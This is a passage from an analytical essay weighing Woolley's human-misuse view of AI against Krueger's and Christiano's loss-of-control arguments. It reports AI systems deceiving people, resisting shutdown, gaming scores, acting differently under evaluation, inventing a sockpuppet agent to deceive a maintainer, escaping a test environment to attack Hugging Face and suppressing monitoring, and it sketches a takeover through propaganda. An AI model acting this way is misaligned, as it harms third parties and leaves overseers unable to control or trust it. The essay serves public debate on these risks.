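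The lack of evidence for autonomous campaigns is less reassuring than it would be for crude bots, which investigators could catch by their repeated photographs and identical posts. A well-made swarm would leave fewer such signs. Still, people ran the campaigns that researchers have documented, much as Woolley would expect. Someone would have to start a swarm and would be responsible for doing so, but might have little idea what it was posting a month later. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that large groups of agents could develop new norms and abandon the constraints built into them. If that projection came true, human misuse would have turned into a loss of control.

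## The case that autonomous AI is itself a danger, and where it parts from Woolley

Woolley and his co-author Dean Jackson accept that losing control of AI is a real risk, though they think people often sensationalize it. Some AI researchers consider it the most urgent risk, and two of them explained why in 2026. David Krueger of the University of Montreal wrote about Moltbook in The Guardian less than a month after Woolley did, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November.

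### Krueger on agents that escape control

Krueger (2026), in *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, treats Moltbook as a warning. He acknowledges that people instruct the agents, that some people have posed as agents to advertise products, and that a post calling for a "total purge" of humanity was probably somebody's joke. He is more troubled by the upvotes and sympathetic comments the post received, presumably from other AIs. These agents can also send messages, handle documents and make purchases.

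Krueger argues that people hand tasks to agents for convenience and give up some control each time. Summer Yue, who directs alignment (work on making AI do what people want) at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. Researchers have also documented AI systems misrepresenting their goals, trying to copy themselves and disabling shutdown mechanisms. Krueger fears that such abilities could eventually let an AI survive and reproduce without people. He doubts that testing would give enough warning, because an agent that seems safe in isolation may act differently among many others, and no test can reproduce a social world that keeps changing.

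Moltbook is the weakest part of this case. Fortune reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found he could pose as any agent on the site and edit any post, and that he said nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. The reactions that alarmed Krueger may therefore have come from people. The Cascade Institute thinks the bots were repeating patterns in response to human prompts, but it also thinks the site's poor security was a good reason to take Moltbook seriously. Krueger has better evidence in the research on shutdown.

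### Christiano on training for a high score

Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In September 2026 he joined the company's nonprofit board.

He worries mainly about what training rewards. As Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarizes the lectures, developers give an AI an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people. Helpful answers usually earn good ratings, but a system can sometimes get the score more easily by cheating, for instance by hiding a mistake from whoever is grading it. If the cheating works, training reinforces it. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Christiano thinks that agents trained to get as much reward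 as possible might undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents show this is no longer just theoretical.

More capable systems could make the problem worse because they would be better at finding ways to cheat. They can also recognize tests, and Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A developer who sees a system behave well in a test therefore can't be sure it will do so after release.

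Developers might also have little time to fix this. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes a feedback loop that could begin once AI can do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then provide more and better automated researchers to make the next one. He calls the evidence about this loop very uncertain, and thinks full automation could take from several months to several years.

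Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

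These numbers are one expert's judgement, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. But Woolley's complaint that hype about powerful machines raises AI companies' valuations doesn't fit Christiano well, because Christiano is asking those companies, including the one whose board he sits on, to slow down.

### Can software do what nobody intended?

One of Christiano's examples comes close to Woolley's own subject. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site and met resistance from the person who maintained the code. The agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. People used the sockpuppets Woolley studied for their own ends, whereas on Christiano's account this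 agent itself decided to invent a supporter while working on a task the evaluators had set.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument about scores, and the incident is hard to describe as any person's misuse of a tool.

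A defender of Woolley can answer that people built these agents, decided to test them and chose the safeguards. California makes much the same argument in its 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sounded much like Woolley when he told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Georgia Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026).

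OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

If California proves its case, OpenAI is responsible, but the agents may still be a danger in themselves. A laboratory that lets a virus escape is responsible for the outbreak, but doctors still have to deal with a virus that spreads without anyone's help. California says in its complaint that the models "do not behave predictably" and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that appears in Christiano's September statement.

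How to prevent the next incident depends on the kind of hazard. If the problem was misuse, investigators would look for someone who wanted the harm, but nobody has identified such a person here. If it was negligent design, OpenAI needed a more secure test environment and closer monitoring, both of which would probably have helped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so the episode doesn't show whether attentive staff could have stopped the agents.

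But monitoring is less dependable when the software can interfere with it. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had discovered agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The break-in therefore looks like both negligent design and loss of control, and a company that fixed only the negligence might still have agents working against its safeguards.

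Woolley's older account of the bot as a proxy partly allows for this. But the bot that surprised its owner in Amsterdam only produced semi-random text, while OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack for about two and a half days in pursuit of something no person had asked for. Woolley's statement in *The Reality Game* that tools "do not act on their own" can still be read as a claim about who deserves the blame, but it poorly describes what those agents did.

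### How capable AI is and how fast it is improving

Woolley wrote in February 2026 that most researchers thought neither AGI nor the singularity was "remotely close". The evidence published since then points to fast progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of its base models' loss, which measures how well they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Lower loss is better. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

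Finished models have improved quickly too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

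On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until, near the end, Claude was far ahead (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Earlier, Christiano had cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, according to Constantin (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*,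 2026).

None of this shows that AGI had arrived in February, or even by the end of the year. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Woolley may also have described researchers' opinions accurately when he wrote. But someone who repeated "remotely close" in December would have to explain why a system that helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics was still so far from matching people.

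The normal-technology view, which Woolley uses to support his position, has developed since he wrote. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan still expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, but also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematical proofs and Epoch's research tasks are good examples of the easily verified kind.

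The essay treats it as a serious possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. It therefore supports Woolley's doubts about sudden social transformation, but gives no reason to expect AI itself to improve slowly.

Slow adoption of AI might not prevent a loss of control. If hospitals and courts take years to adopt AI, people have time to notice mistakes and write rules. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had adopted them. Christiano's feedback loop would likewise run inside a few companies. A supporter of the normal-technology view could reply that a system in a data centre still needs outside people, businesses and machines to gain lasting power, and that these would slow it down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside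 a data centre could become too capable for people to control. No existing system has tested the two views.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that even if the risk is real, talking about it could do harm by drawing attention from problems that AI already causes. Wilson (2025), reviewing the book in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, reports that they see predictions of human extinction as another way of promoting the technology. They think such predictions also reassure people that the industry is looking after them by "aligning" AI with human values.

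The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Across the experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

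This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another. But distraction could still occur in a legislature, which has limited days in session, or at a newspaper, which has a limited number of reporters. An experiment with headlines can't show how either would divide its time. The experiment also doesn't refute Bender and Hanna's point about promotion, because a company might benefit from frightening claims about its products even if the public stays worried about bias.

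Woolley comes close to the distraction argument but doesn't quite make it. In 2020 he told readers to worry less about humanlike machines than about people who build machines badly, but he didn't say that one worry displaces the other. In February 2026 he complained that hype benefits companies and states. He and Jackson have also argued for watching near and distant risks together. Hoes and Gilardi's participants seem to have done that, so the experiments don't count against him.

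### Rules for people or limits on machines

Woolley's remedies mostly concern what people do with AI and how they build it. He wants stronger journalism, laws that hold companies responsible, and designers who consider human rights before release. Krueger supports some rules of this kind. He suggests that developers give each AI system a clear, limited purpose and show that it is fit for it, and that companies report whether people widely use a product in other ways. In a Fortune commentary three weeks after the Guardian article, Krueger (2026) wrote that the public must demand protection from AI companies and from government, which is close to Woolley's view that these are political choices.

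The suit against OpenAI is one of the accountability measures. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. A large enough penalty would give every developer a reason to build safer test environments. But penalties come after the harm, and Christiano worries about an event from which there would be no recovery.

Krueger thinks rules on use can't be enough because governments will struggle to stop people from handing control to AI. The software that turns a chatbot into an agent is open source, and anyone can download many powerful models. He therefore wants enforceable international limits on how capable AI systems can become. Woolley faces the same difficulty with propagandists who ignore the rules, but he responds by strengthening platforms and citizens against them.

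Christiano's most immediate proposal is narrower. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months at least, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its work and race ahead. He also told his Toronto audience that slowing down would mean "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while developers improve their safeguards. He admits that few people share his view on a pause.

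Limits on capability have drawbacks that rules on misuse don't. They would apply to careful developers as well as careless ones and delay useful systems along with dangerous ones. Governments would also have to inspect companies closely and agree on limits with rival governments. Woolley, who has warned that hype about intelligent machines increases the power of states, might reasonably ask who would supervise the inspectors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan prefer to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

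Resilience would also matter in the takeover Christiano fears, because part of it would be a propaganda campaign. He told his audience that an AI trying to escape human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could spread so much confusion that an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The independent journalism Woolley wants for democracy's sake would make that confusion harder to create. But journalism wouldn't make the AI less capable, so Krueger and Christiano also want limits on development.
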